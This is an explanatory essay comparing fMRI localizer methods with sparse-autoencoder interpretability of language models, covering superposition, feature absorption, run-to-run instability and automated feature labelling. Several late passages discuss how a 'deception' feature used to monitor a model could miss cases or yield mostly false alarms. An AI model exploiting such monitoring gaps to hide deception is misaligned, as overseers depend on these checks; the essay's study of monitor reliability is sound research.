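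Gordon and colleagues also looked for evidence outside human fMRI. Scans of macaques suggested two similar regions. Surgeons had stimulated patients' motor cortex with electrodes, and the records showed a spot matching the middle region where stimulation had never produced a movement. The stimulation result is weak by itself, because stimulating the motor cortex often produces no response. The movement tasks and the repeated maps are better evidence.

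Gordon and colleagues could still see the three regions in group averages of up to 4,000 people once they knew what to look for, provided they displayed only the strongest correlations. As they loosened the threshold, the regions merged with their neighbours sooner in the group averages than in individual maps. Averaging is therefore most damaging to areas that are small, like the two parts of the default network, or that vary a lot in position between people. Larger and more regular features can remain in the data but become easy to overlook.

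Such studies are expensive, and four or seven people can't show how common a layout is. *A precision functional atlas of personalized network topography and probabilities* partly addresses this with individual network maps from more than 9,900 people. The networks lay in roughly the same places in everyone, but their exact layout varied greatly. Using regions where most people have the same network gave more reproducible maps of executive function than using a standard division based on group averages.

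### Finding the region in each person

A functional localizer takes minutes instead of hours because it is used to find only one thing. Lipkin and colleagues measured language responses with the same steps as Tuckute and colleagues. They used the same contrast to select the top 10% of voxels within broad search areas, then measured the responses of those voxels in held-out data. The search areas, six in the left hemisphere and their mirror images in the right, came from earlier maps of 220 people. They held out each run in turn and averaged the results, so every run contributed to the measurement.

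A researcher can then measure how the selected voxels respond to a new task and average the responses across people, even if each person's language voxels lie in a different place within the search area. AI researchers have since adapted the procedure to look for language units in language models.

Holding back a run prevents circular analysis, in which a researcher uses the same data to choose voxels and to measure their preference. This error makes noise look selective, as in the earlier example of small voxels, and also exaggerates real preferences. Suppose a search area has 1,000 voxels that all truly prefer sentences by 0.5% of the signal, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.4%. The 100 voxels with the highest measurements will show an average preference of about 1.2%, but in a new run the same voxels will average about 0.5%.

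Saxe and colleagues call a common form of this error "voxel-sniffing". A researcher predicts that a region will respond more to task A than to task B, searches the neighbourhood for the voxel with the largest difference, and then presents that voxel's responses as confirmation. Localizers also reduce the number of tests. If a researcher wants at most a 5% chance of any false positive, a simple correction requires p < 0.01 in each of five regions, but p < 0.000001 in each of 50,000 voxels. Saxe and colleagues report that 49% of 1,705 articles in one database gave only uncorrected p-values.

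### Two kinds of tissue in Broca's area

Researchers have long disagreed about whether Broca's area is specialised for language or helps with demanding tasks in general. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, tested whether different parts of the area do each. They had 40 people read sentences and lists of nonwords, with a short memory test after each. The nonwords were harder to remember, so a voxel's stronger response to nonwords might reflect difficulty, while a stronger response to sentences might reflect language.

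They searched within Brodmann areas 45 and 44, two anatomical divisions of Broca's area, and kept every voxel that passed p < 0.001. This threshold can leave a person with no region, whereas taking the top 10% of voxels always produces one. Even so, at least 90% of people had language voxels, and at least 90% had general-purpose voxels. The language voxels had general-purpose voxels in front, behind, above and below them, and their position differed slightly from person to person.

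Between 13 and 16 people also did an easier and a harder version of each of six other tasks. The table gives the extra response to the harder version, as a percentage of the signal. The bottom row gives the sentence or nonword preference that defined each set of voxels, measured in a separate run.

| Task | Language voxels, area 45 | Language voxels, area 44 | General voxels, area 45 | General voxels, area 44 |
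|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | −0.02 | 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.22 |
| Memory for locations | −0.33 | −0.15 | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Memory for digits | −0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Suppressing a response, version 1 | −0.12 | −0.04 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Suppressing a response, version 2 | −0.20 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Stroop task | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Defining contrast | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

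The general-purpose voxels responded reliably to difficulty in every case except digit memory in area 45. The language voxels in area 45 did not respond to difficulty in any task, but those in area 44 responded almost as much to harder digit memory and to the Stroop task, in which people must ignore a distracting word or feature, as they did to sentences over nonwords. Both tasks may involve silent speech or reading, so the area 44 voxels might still process something linguistic, but "language-selective" describes the area 45 voxels better.

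An average across all of Broca's area would have mixed the two kinds of tissue, which probably helps explain why activity in Poldrack's cube was such weak evidence of language, with a Bayes factor of only 2.3. Damage to the area will also usually affect both kinds, so a patient's language difficulties may have more than one cause.

Comparisons between individual and template regions show the same kind of mixing as the invented example. According to *The Extended Language Network*, a fixed set of template voxels includes some that don't respond to language in a given person, which lowers the response to sentences. It may also include some from the neighbouring general-purpose network, which raises the response to a memory task. Lipkin and colleagues found that template regions underestimate language responses, even when the regions came from their own atlas. Saxe and colleagues report that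 the fusiform face area responded more strongly to faces, and tended to respond more weakly to other objects, when they defined it in each person instead of from the group.

Researchers can't add a localizer to a finished study. As a partial remedy, they can look up a published coordinate in Lipkin and colleagues' atlas and see what share of people have language voxels there. If the share is 40%, activity at that coordinate is weak evidence that the participants were using language.

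### Minds and attention in the right temporo-parietal junction

Individual localizers have not separated functions this clearly in every region. The right temporo-parietal junction (TPJ) is where the temporal and parietal lobes meet, above and behind the right ear. Saxe and colleagues consider part of the TPJ one of the few regions with a well-established function, which is understanding what another person believes. Researchers usually find it by comparing responses to stories about someone's false belief with responses to stories about an outdated photograph or map. Both kinds of story require the reader to distinguish a false description from the truth, but only the first kind involves a mind.

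The right TPJ also responds when people have to redirect their attention to something in an unexpected place. In 2008, Jason Mitchell reported that the region identified with belief stories responded during such an attention task. The following year, Scholz and colleagues, including Saxe, used higher-resolution scans and reported two neighbouring but distinct regions.

The difficulty arises partly because a localizer removes differences between people but leaves the blur within each brain. Suppose two small patches lie 5 mm apart, and the scanner and later smoothing spread each response to a width of 7.2 mm, as calculated earlier for a typical 3-tesla scan. The signal at the centre of each patch would include about a quarter of the other's peak response, even if no neuron responded to both tasks. The tasks may also overlap, since a reader following a story about a mistaken belief has to shift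 attention between what is true and what the character thinks. In that case, a response to both tasks would not establish either attention or reasoning about minds as the tissue's main function.

Resting scans may help separate reasoning about minds from memory. Braga and Buckner's network B extends into the TPJ, and network A's nearest region lies further back. This agrees with earlier findings that thinking about other people's minds activates the TPJ and that remembering past events activates the area behind it. But Braga and Buckner did not test attention, so their networks don't resolve whether one region or two respond to beliefs and surprises. Until researchers agree on that, activity in the right TPJ is weaker evidence that someone is reasoning about minds than the name of its localizer suggests.

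### The 2006 exchange over localizers

By 2006, localizers had become so common in vision research that reviewers demanded them. Friston, Rotshtein and colleagues argued in *A critique of functional localisers* that separate localizer scans are often unnecessary and can bias a study's conclusions. *Divide and conquer* replied to this critique, and two of the critics, Friston and Henson, responded in *Commentary on: Divide and conquer* (2006).

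Both sides accepted that brains differ and that a template matches them imperfectly. Friston and Henson pointed out that researchers can deal with this by analysing each person's brain separately, voxel by voxel. They objected to running the localizer separately from the main experiment and to averaging over all the voxels it selects.

Their alternative to a separate scan was a factorial design, which includes every combination of two factors. To study how attention affects the fusiform face area, for example, a researcher would scan attended faces, ignored faces, attended objects and ignored objects. One contrast finds the face voxels and another measures attention:

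faces = (attended faces + ignored faces) − (attended objects + ignored objects)
attention = (attended faces + attended objects) − (ignored faces + ignored objects)

The random error in attended faces has a plus sign in both contrasts, and the error in ignored objects has a minus sign in both. Each of the other two errors has a plus sign in one contrast and a minus sign in the other. If all four errors are independent and equally large, the two contrasts are uncorrelated. Choosing voxels by their preference for faces then does not favour those with a high or low attention effect, so the researcher can use the same data for both. But if the researcher scanned ignored objects for half as long as the other conditions, that condition would be noisier and the two contrasts would be correlated.

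Saxe and colleagues objected that the same data would still exaggerate the preference for faces. Friston and Henson replied that nobody would test the effect used to select the voxels. Both are right, because the researcher can measure attention without a separate localizer but needs new data to report how strongly the region prefers faces. Saxe and colleagues also argued that testing every combination of conditions uses scanning time on some that nobody cares about. Friston and Henson answered that if people perform one task during a separate localizer and another during the main experiment, the researcher can't tell whether the task has changed the region's preference for faces.

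Friston and Henson called the claim that localizers increase statistical power "nonsense". They argued that power depends on how much of the brain a researcher searches, and that anyone can restrict a voxel-by-voxel analysis to the same small area. They were right about the statistics, but a small area defined on the template would still contain different tissue in different people.

Averaging over the selected voxels is harder to defend in general, because opposite changes in different voxels can cancel out, just as opposite changes in different neurons can within one voxel. Saxe and colleagues agreed that researchers should test whether a region is uniform instead of assuming it is, and noted that the same caution applies to anyone who relies on single voxels.

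Friston and Henson also warned that a researcher who studies only one region can't know whether the rest of the brain responds in the same way. Saxe and colleagues recommended comparing several regions. In their example, three neighbouring visual areas all responded to images of body parts, but only the right extrastriate body area responded more when the images showed the body from another person's viewpoint. Laboratories in Wales and the United States both found this, although a whole-brain analysis of twelve people had missed it. The comparison shows that the effect is specific to that area among the three, but it doesn't test the rest of the brain.

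Some people might also use one region for a task while others use a different one. A localizer would treat the two regions as the same because they have the same preference. Restricting the search to a broad area reduces this risk if the area is small enough to exclude distant regions, but researchers should still report where each person's voxels were.

Researchers still use localizers, although Friston and Henson predicted that they would disappear as scans became finer and pattern analysis spread. Lipkin and colleagues' atlas relied on localizer scans collected until 2021, and researchers published new localizer studies in 2026. However, practice has moved towards the critics on one point, the use of group analysis. EvLab, the laboratory behind the language localizer, says in its *FAQ* that it is sometimes a good idea to run a traditional group analysis as well.

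### The contrast, the fixed share and the name

A localizer can only find what its contrast measures. In the Broca's area study, the general-purpose voxels appeared because nonwords were harder to remember than sentences. If the task had made the two equally difficult, the same subtraction might have missed them. Campbell and Tyler (2018), in *Language-related domain-specific and domain-general systems in the human brain*, argue that general-purpose regions appear in language studies only because of the tasks people perform. When they measured how people process sentence structure while listening naturally, without a task, they found activity only in the left frontotemporal system and the auditory network. They consider sentence structure arguably the only function specific to language, whereas Lipkin and colleagues hold that their language network also processes word meanings.

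For language, however, the region depends little on the details of the contrast. Lipkin and colleagues pooled ten versions of their localizer, with different materials and tasks, and found a clear preference for language in each. The atlas hardly changed when they used only the most common version. This is a limited test, because that version supplied 624 of the 806 people and only 13 people listened instead of reading. Resting scans provide an independent check because they involve no contrast. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* describes a network in individual people that closely matches the one the localizer finds, and its last study found the network in all five new participants.

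Choosing a fixed share of voxels creates a different problem, because every search area has a top 10%, even if none of its voxels responds preferentially to language. Lipkin and colleagues chose a fixed share because overall BOLD signal strength differs between people for reasons that may be unrelated to language. In their atlas, the weakest voxel in a person's top 10% had a t-value of 1.73 on average, which about 4% of voxels with no preferential response would exceed by chance. The number of voxels per person that passed p < 0.001 in the left-hemisphere search areas ranged from 0 to 4,887, and the fixed-share rule would still have assigned a "language region" to the person with none.

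Held-out data usually show when this matters. Across the left-hemisphere regions, the median person's preference for language in held-out data was 1.28% of the signal, and three quarters of people had at least 0.88%. The lowest value was −0.28%, so at least one person's selected voxels responded more to the control condition. For the other network, *Domain-general and language-specific contributions to speech production in a second language* reports that the top 10% of voxels for a difficult memory task in the left putamen, a structure deep in the brain, did not reliably prefer the harder version in independent data (p = 0.061). The putamen may still have such voxels, but a researcher shouldn't describe the selected ones as a general-purpose region and then interpret their response to speech.

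A region's name can imply more than its contrast supports. Friston and Henson complained that many people outside the field believe faces are processed in the fusiform face area, although the same contrast also activates other parts of the brain. They suggested that early equipment contributed to this impression, because many of the first studies used a detector placed over the back of the head, which was less sensitive to regions further forward. In *Divide and conquer*, Saxe and colleagues had already defended naming regions, writing that "a name is a tool, not a conclusion" and that anatomical names mislead too. For example, activity reported in "the fusiform gyrus" is usually in only a small part of it.

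Researchers can check a region's name by testing it against other explanations for the region's response. In 1998, Epstein and Kanwisher found a region that responded more to scenes, including furnished rooms, than to faces or single objects. This contrast could not show whether the region responded to places or merely to several objects at once. They used it to locate the region, then showed people furnished rooms, the same rooms empty, and the furniture without the room. Empty rooms produced as strong a response as furnished ones, which supported the name "parahippocampal place area".

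### Do localizers help pattern analysis?

Researchers often train a classifier separately on each person's voxels, so it can use a pattern that exists only in that person's brain. Differences between people therefore matter less than they do in a group average, but they still matter when the researcher chooses which voxels to give the classifier.

Suppose a person's true region has 100 voxels, each as weakly informative as those in the earlier classifier example, where 100 independent voxels gave 84% accuracy. If the researcher uses a template region of the same size, and the regions shift as they did at the start, on average only 44 of its voxels will belong to the person's own region. If the other 56 carry no information, even an ideal classifier would be right only 75% of the time. An individual localizer would bring accuracy back to 84%.

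But the template region may include voxels from a neighbouring region whose activity differs between the conditions for another reason, such as difficulty. The classifier could then do better with the template region than with the person's own region, and the extra accuracy would count against the claim that the information lies in the region of interest. A localizer can also discard useful voxels, since voxels that carry information about a process may not respond more strongly to it overall.

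The comparisons that favour individual localizers, by Saxe and colleagues, Lipkin and colleagues and *The Extended Language Network*, all measured average responses, so they don't establish that localizers make classifiers more accurate. Localizers more clearly help researchers interpret what a classifier finds. Saxe and colleagues describe a study in which patterns within the fusiform face area distinguished faces from other things but not, for example, bottles from shoes, which they took as further evidence that the region is selective for faces. As the recordings from macaques showed, a classifier's failure is weak evidence that neurons lack the information. But the researchers had located the area in each person, so the success with faces was less likely to have come from neighbouring tissue.

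## Are neurons and learned features too coarse a unit, as voxels are?

Researchers can read every activation in an artificial network exactly, so a unit does not pool the signals of smaller parts as a voxel does. Yet many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. This mixing comes from how the network stores information, so better measurement can't remove it. Researchers try to undo it mathematically, mostly with sparse autoencoders, but the resulting features depend partly on the autoencoder's size and on chance details of its training.

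### How three features fit into two units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) attributes polysemantic units to layers storing more features than they have units. A layer with two units can store only two features if their directions must be at right angles. It can store more if the directions overlap, which is called superposition.

Suppose a layer with two units stores features A, B and C in directions 120 degrees apart:

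A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Both units respond to more than one feature. Unit 1's activation rises for A and falls for B and C, while unit 2's rises for B and falls for C. The next layer reads a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

| Active features | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
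|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Many networks then apply a step called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The readings are then exactly correct when only A is active. When A and B are both active, each reads at half strength, and when all three are active, the readings are the same as when none are.

These errors matter little if the features are rarely active. If three features are each independently active on half of all inputs, 57% of the inputs that activate any of them activate more than one. If each is active on 1% of inputs, the figure falls to 1%.

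Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer units and then recover it. With five features and two units, a network whose features were always active kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never used superposition, which means storing more features than there are units. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes that the same kind of model can use superposition and still leave some features out.

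Larger layers have much more room for features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of units. However, Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results apply to real networks.

A single unit in this example is as ambiguous as a voxel containing two kinds of neuron, but the two units together identify any one active feature exactly. A researcher who knew the three directions could therefore tell the features apart without a finer measurement, although in a real network the researcher has to discover the directions.

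### How a sparse autoencoder tries to separate them

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs a large amount of text through a model and collects the activations of one layer. The autoencoder turns each list of activations, a, into a longer list of feature strengths, f, and then uses these to build an approximation, â, of the original:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)
â = W₂f + b₂

Each column of W₂ is the direction of one learned feature, and researchers call the whole set a dictionary. In the simplest version, training adjusts the weights to make this sum as small as possible:

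loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + ...)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that makes the autoencoder use few features at a time. Researchers fix the length of each direction at 1, since the autoencoder could otherwise reduce the penalty by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. A common alternative, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input.

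Given enough examples of the two-unit layer's activations, an autoencoder with three features could learn the directions of A, B and C. This would replace two ambiguous units with three features that each stand for one thing. But the autoencoder is trained only on the activations, without information about which properties of the text matter or what later layers do with them.

### Does a larger dictionary contain finer features?

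The researcher has to choose the size of the dictionary, and the choice changes the features. In one example of this effect, called feature splitting, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, while a larger one had three, for letters, digits and encoded text.

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether some dictionary size gives a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and impossible to divide further. They compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features for GPT-2, an early language model, by adding features from the larger dictionary to the smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had lacked that information, and if it got worse, the added features duplicated information already there.

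Features that improved the reconstruction tended to have no close counterpart in the small dictionary, which was therefore incomplete. The researchers measured closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. In the larger dictionary, 657 features had low similarity to every feature in the small one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts had a similarity of about 0.3.

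Large dictionaries have the opposite problem, because the penalty can be lower when one feature combines simpler ones. Suppose a model represents colour and shape in directions at right angles, and its input is a blue square. Separate "blue" and "square" features, each at strength 1, give a penalty of 2λ. A single "blue square" feature can produce the same activations at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. With three colours and three shapes, a large dictionary may learn nine combinations instead of the six features the model uses.

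Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It described each of 49,152 directions as a sum of about four simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

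The parts accounted for only 55% of the variation among the directions, so "Einstein" may contain something that their sum leaves out. But the experiment shows that a feature with a clear label can still have parts. Leask and colleagues recommended trying several sizes and choosing one that suits the task. They were unsure whether canonical features exist, and had studied only two language models.

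### When a general feature misses its own examples

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a fault that is harder to notice while studying how Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, represents the first letter of a word. One feature seemed to mean "starts with S", but it stayed at zero for the word "short", and a feature for that specific word was active instead.

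That feature's direction contained a small component of "starts with S", about a fifth as large as the main feature's. But the feature was about five times as active, so it supplied a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it had a far larger effect on the model's ability to name the first letter than ablating any other feature. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

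This is called absorption, and it too results from rewarding sparsity. Every "short" starts with S, so if the feature for "short" also represents the first letter, the autoencoder can activate one feature instead of two. Chanin and colleagues confirmed the cause with four synthetic features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one occurred only together with another, the autoencoder learned a general feature that didn't activate in those cases and a specific feature that represented both.

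Researchers found absorption, in which a more specific feature activates in place of a general one, in every language-model autoencoder they tested, hundreds in all. An inactive feature is therefore only weak evidence that the information is missing, as is a classifier's failure to decode it from fMRI data. Someone who monitored a model through a general feature for deception could miss the cases where a more specific feature activated instead.

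### Different runs, different features

An autoencoder's random starting weights affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the starting weights. They matched each feature in one with a feature in the other, once by comparing the weights that detect features and once by comparing the weights that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if both comparisons gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

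In Pythia 160M, a small language model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. In Llama 3 8B, a larger model, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared 30%. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear explanations, so a single run probably misses features that researchers would find interesting. Paulo and Belrose concluded that the set of features an autoencoder learns is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of what the model "truly" uses.

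A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out this problem. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of text with one trained on 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Training on 5 million tokens gave nearly as good a reconstruction. But in one Gemma-2-2B comparison, only 2% of the features strictly matched those of the 500-million-token autoencoder, and 29% did after training on 50 million tokens. More data did not consistently reduce absorption either.

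### Do the features share a stable space?

The autoencoders may have found the same information even if their features differ. Rotating the three directions 120 degrees apart by 60 degrees gives three new directions, each with a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to its nearest old one. None would count as a match, even though both sets span the same plane.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found evidence of something similar in GPT-2. They trained 96 autoencoders of 16,384 features each, changing only the starting weights. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. They compared only the directions that rebuild the activations, so these figures are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's.

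The unstable features had weak effects individually. Removing a set of them harmed the model's next-word predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. They were also active less often, and more of them responded to fragments of words. As a group, however, they occupied much the same subspace from run to run, meaning a similar set of directions within the layer's activity. The main directions from one run captured most of the variation among another run's unstable features.

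To show how this can happen, Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but the features they learned for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers acknowledge that this shows a possible cause and doesn't prove that it explains every unstable feature in a real model. In GPT-2, the unstable features spread over the equivalent of about 60% of the layer's dimensions, so the stable subspace is too large to count as one localized function.

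Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, are more optimistic about the features themselves. They assume that a model's activations are sums of a few features from a fixed set, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger dictionaries recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers. About 70% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 had a close match in each of five larger dictionaries, the largest of which had 131,072 features.

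General features that had disappeared could also return. A feature for text beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then more accurate again in the largest dictionaries. This drop in accuracy went away when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many features at once as the largest, so some splitting may come from too strict a limit on active features. The smaller dictionaries also combined some concepts in a single feature. For example, one feature covered both mathematical transforms and the Transformers films, which the largest dictionary represented separately.

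These results are good evidence against the idea that all features keep splitting as dictionaries grow, though 30% of the features failed to persist. They don't show that the same holds for models that write text. Stability also can't show that a feature is correct, because the pressure for sparsity is the same in every run, so every run can absorb "starts with S" into "short" in the same way.

### Features of the activations or features of the model?

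Even a stable dictionary might describe the activations without describing the computation. Suppose a layer has two units and the next layer uses only their sum. The activations (3, 1) and (1, 3) then have the same effect on the model's output. But an autoencoder that reconstructed one as the other would have a squared error of 8, so training strongly pushes it to learn a difference that does not affect the output.

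The reverse can happen when several units compute one quantity. Ten units might together approximate the square of a number, which the next layer obtains as a particular weighted sum of their activations. Training an autoencoder on the ten activations does not specifically favor finding that sum. The inputs can also contain regularities that the model never uses, and some of these will carry over into its activations.

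Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a related objection in his essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. He accepts that models represent many features as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way. A model could have a feature that works like a variable a program uses to count how often it has repeated a step, and nobody would understand that feature by looking only at the texts that activate it. A model might also follow a rule of chess through many small circuits, without any direction for the rule.

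One reply is that researchers can test whether features affect the model's behaviour, as Chanin and colleagues did by ablating the feature for "short". Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, went further by comparing learned features with ones they had built for a known task. In this task, GPT-2 has to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Earlier research had shown that it uses the two names and their order. For each name and order, the researchers computed a direction by averaging the activations over the relevant sentences and subtracting the overall average.

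They could then change a name inside the model by swapping one direction for another. Some autoencoders trained on these sentences worked about as well for this as the directions they had built. This is good evidence that autoencoders can find directions the model uses. But the test requires researchers to know the relevant properties in advance, and some of the autoencoders split what seemed to be one concept into many features. Smith replies that autoencoders can be useful without giving a complete account of the model. This is a weaker claim than saying that autoencoder features are the model's basic parts.

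### The blur that analysts add

Researchers can also mix different patterns of activity together when they summarise a network, for example by averaging a feature's strength over a text. Suppose a feature has a strength of 10 on one token of a 50-token text and zero on the rest. Its average is 0.2, the same as for a feature with a constant strength of 0.2.

Averaging over parts of the network can hide opposite effects. GPT-2 completes the sentence about Mary and John partly with attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Some heads raise the probability of the right name, and others lower it. If one head raised the model's preference for "Mary" by 2 and another lowered it by 1.5, ablating both would reduce it by only 0.5, and neither would seem important. Averaging also dilutes effects, so an effect of 1.2 in only one of GPT-2's twelve layers becomes 0.1 when averaged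 over all of them.

Makelov and colleagues intervened on whole groups of heads because this produced a stronger effect. Their results therefore apply to the group, not to each head in it. They also reported averages over many sentences, but checked that individual sentences gave results close to the average. Such checks are easy in a network because the researcher can always go back to the separate activations.

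### What newer methods claim to improve

Gerasimov and colleagues review methods from 2025 and 2026, most of which try to make features more stable. One ties features to typical examples in the data. Another puts features in a fixed order, so that the first few must give a rough reconstruction and later ones add detail. A third trains the autoencoder on text the model generated, because other text may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

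Gerasimov and colleagues built their own dictionary by pooling the features of several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed the activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary. It was more stable partly because they had selected its features for stability. During the further training, some features drifted towards less stable directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

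Changing how the autoencoder enforces sparsity can also make its features more stable. With about the same number of active features, the older penalty method made 81% of features stable, compared with 52% for TopK, but it explained 83% of the variation in the activations instead of 89%. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) proposes constraining the autoencoder's weights as well. Its stability figures exclude features whose encoder and decoder weights hardly agree.

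Other methods address the gap between activations and computation. Transcoders learn to predict a layer's output from its input, so their features have to describe what the layer does. Some autoencoders are also trained on the model's final output, which discourages distinctions that later layers ignore. Crosscoders learn features that several layers share. All of these methods still favour sparse descriptions, so they could combine "blue" and "square" into one feature if that makes the description sparser.

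A more radical approach splits up the model's weights instead of its activations. The weights determine everything the model computes, including which differences between activations it ignores. But a model has far more weights than activations, so the search is much harder. Weights alone also can't reveal what a model's categories mean. A researcher might work out exactly how a network separates two kinds of input and still need to look at examples to learn what the kinds are.

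## What is established when a neuron or feature is named after what activates it?

A feature is a list of numbers with no name attached. To name it, researchers usually look at the inputs that activate it most and describe what those inputs have in common. Other people then rely on the name. If a feature labelled "deception" becomes active while a language model writes an answer, they may conclude that the model is deceiving someone. This is a reverse inference, and the label alone gives little idea of how strong it is.

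### How features get their labels

A sparse autoencoder can learn tens of thousands of features, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) explains the usual method and tests how informative its scores are.

Researchers run a large collection of text through the model and record how strongly each feature responds to each token. A second language model reads the passages that activated a feature most and writes a short description, such as "song titles". The description is scored by how well a language model can use it to predict where the feature was active. In simulation scoring, the language model predicts the feature's strength at every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths.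 Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use simpler tests. In detection, the language model identifies which passages contain tokens that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it is given passages with certain tokens marked and classifies whether those tokens activated the feature.

Heap and colleagues report the results of detection and fuzzing as an AUROC, which is the probability that the language model doing the scoring ranks a randomly chosen active example above a randomly chosen inactive one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1. A high score shows that the label predicts the feature's activity on text similar to the test examples. It doesn't show that the model being studied uses the feature, or what that model is doing when the feature is active.

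### From an active feature to a deceiving model

Concluding that a model is deceiving someone because its "deception" feature is active requires two inferences. The first is that the text involves deception in some way, an inference that base rates alone can undermine. The second is that the model itself is the deceiver, when it might instead be summarising *Othello* or warning a user about a scam.

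Suppose a concept is present in 0.1% of tokens, and its feature is active on 90% of those and on 0.5% of the rest. In a million tokens, the counts would be:

| | Feature active | Not active | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 4,995 | 994,005 | 999,000 |

The feature is active on 5,895 tokens, and the concept is present in 900 of them, which gives a precision of 15%. Its recall, the share of tokens with the concept on which it is active, is 90%. Its Bayes factor is 0.90/0.005, or 180, compared with 2.3 for language in Poldrack's study of Broca's area. Precision is low despite the high Bayes factor because the concept is so rare.

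With the same feature, the posterior depends heavily on where the researcher uses it:

| Share of tokens with the concept | Probability of the concept when the feature is active |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2% |
| 0.1% | 15% |
| 1% | 65% |
| 10% | 95% |

A feature could therefore be quite reliable in a test designed to provoke deception and nearly useless for detecting it in ordinary conversations. If the feature passed a higher threshold on 50% of the tokens with the concept and 0.01% of the others, precision would rise to 83%, but the feature would miss half of the real cases.

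A label can score well despite the problem, because its score depends on which active examples the researcher tests. If the researcher picks them at random from all 5,895 active tokens, only 15% will fit the label, and even a language model that applies the label perfectly will score about 0.58. But if the feature responds most strongly when the concept is present, and the researcher tests only the strongest activations, the same label will score almost 1.

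### The three meanings of neuron 221

Strong activations can also mislead when they all come from one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this when they tried to interpret individual neurons in BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. They ran 164,246 questions from Quora through the model and looked at those that most activated neuron 221 in its last layer. These questions asked about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to represent song titles.

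They then ran the same model on other texts. In passages from Wikipedia, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 began with dates and described historical events. In novels, the sentences that most activated it described people taking things out of bags and pockets. Someone who had used only one of these collections would have confidently given the neuron a name that was wrong or, at best, described only one of the three patterns.

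To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators look for a pattern in each of many sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained the sentences that most activated a neuron, some contained the sentences furthest along a random direction in the layer's activity, and some contained random sentences. The annotators didn't know which kind of set they were reading.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
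|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

The most telling comparison is with random directions, which are about as likely as neurons to show a pattern. Finding a pattern is therefore almost no evidence that a neuron is a special unit of meaning (the Bayes factor is 0.80/0.82, or about 1). The patterns also changed with the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four text collections.

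Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings produce similar activations, so they form clusters. The ten sentences furthest along any direction will often come from the same cluster and share a topic, even if the direction itself means nothing. Each collection of text has its own clusters, so the topic changes with the collection. Annotators may also see patterns that aren't there, as the 14% for random sentences suggests.

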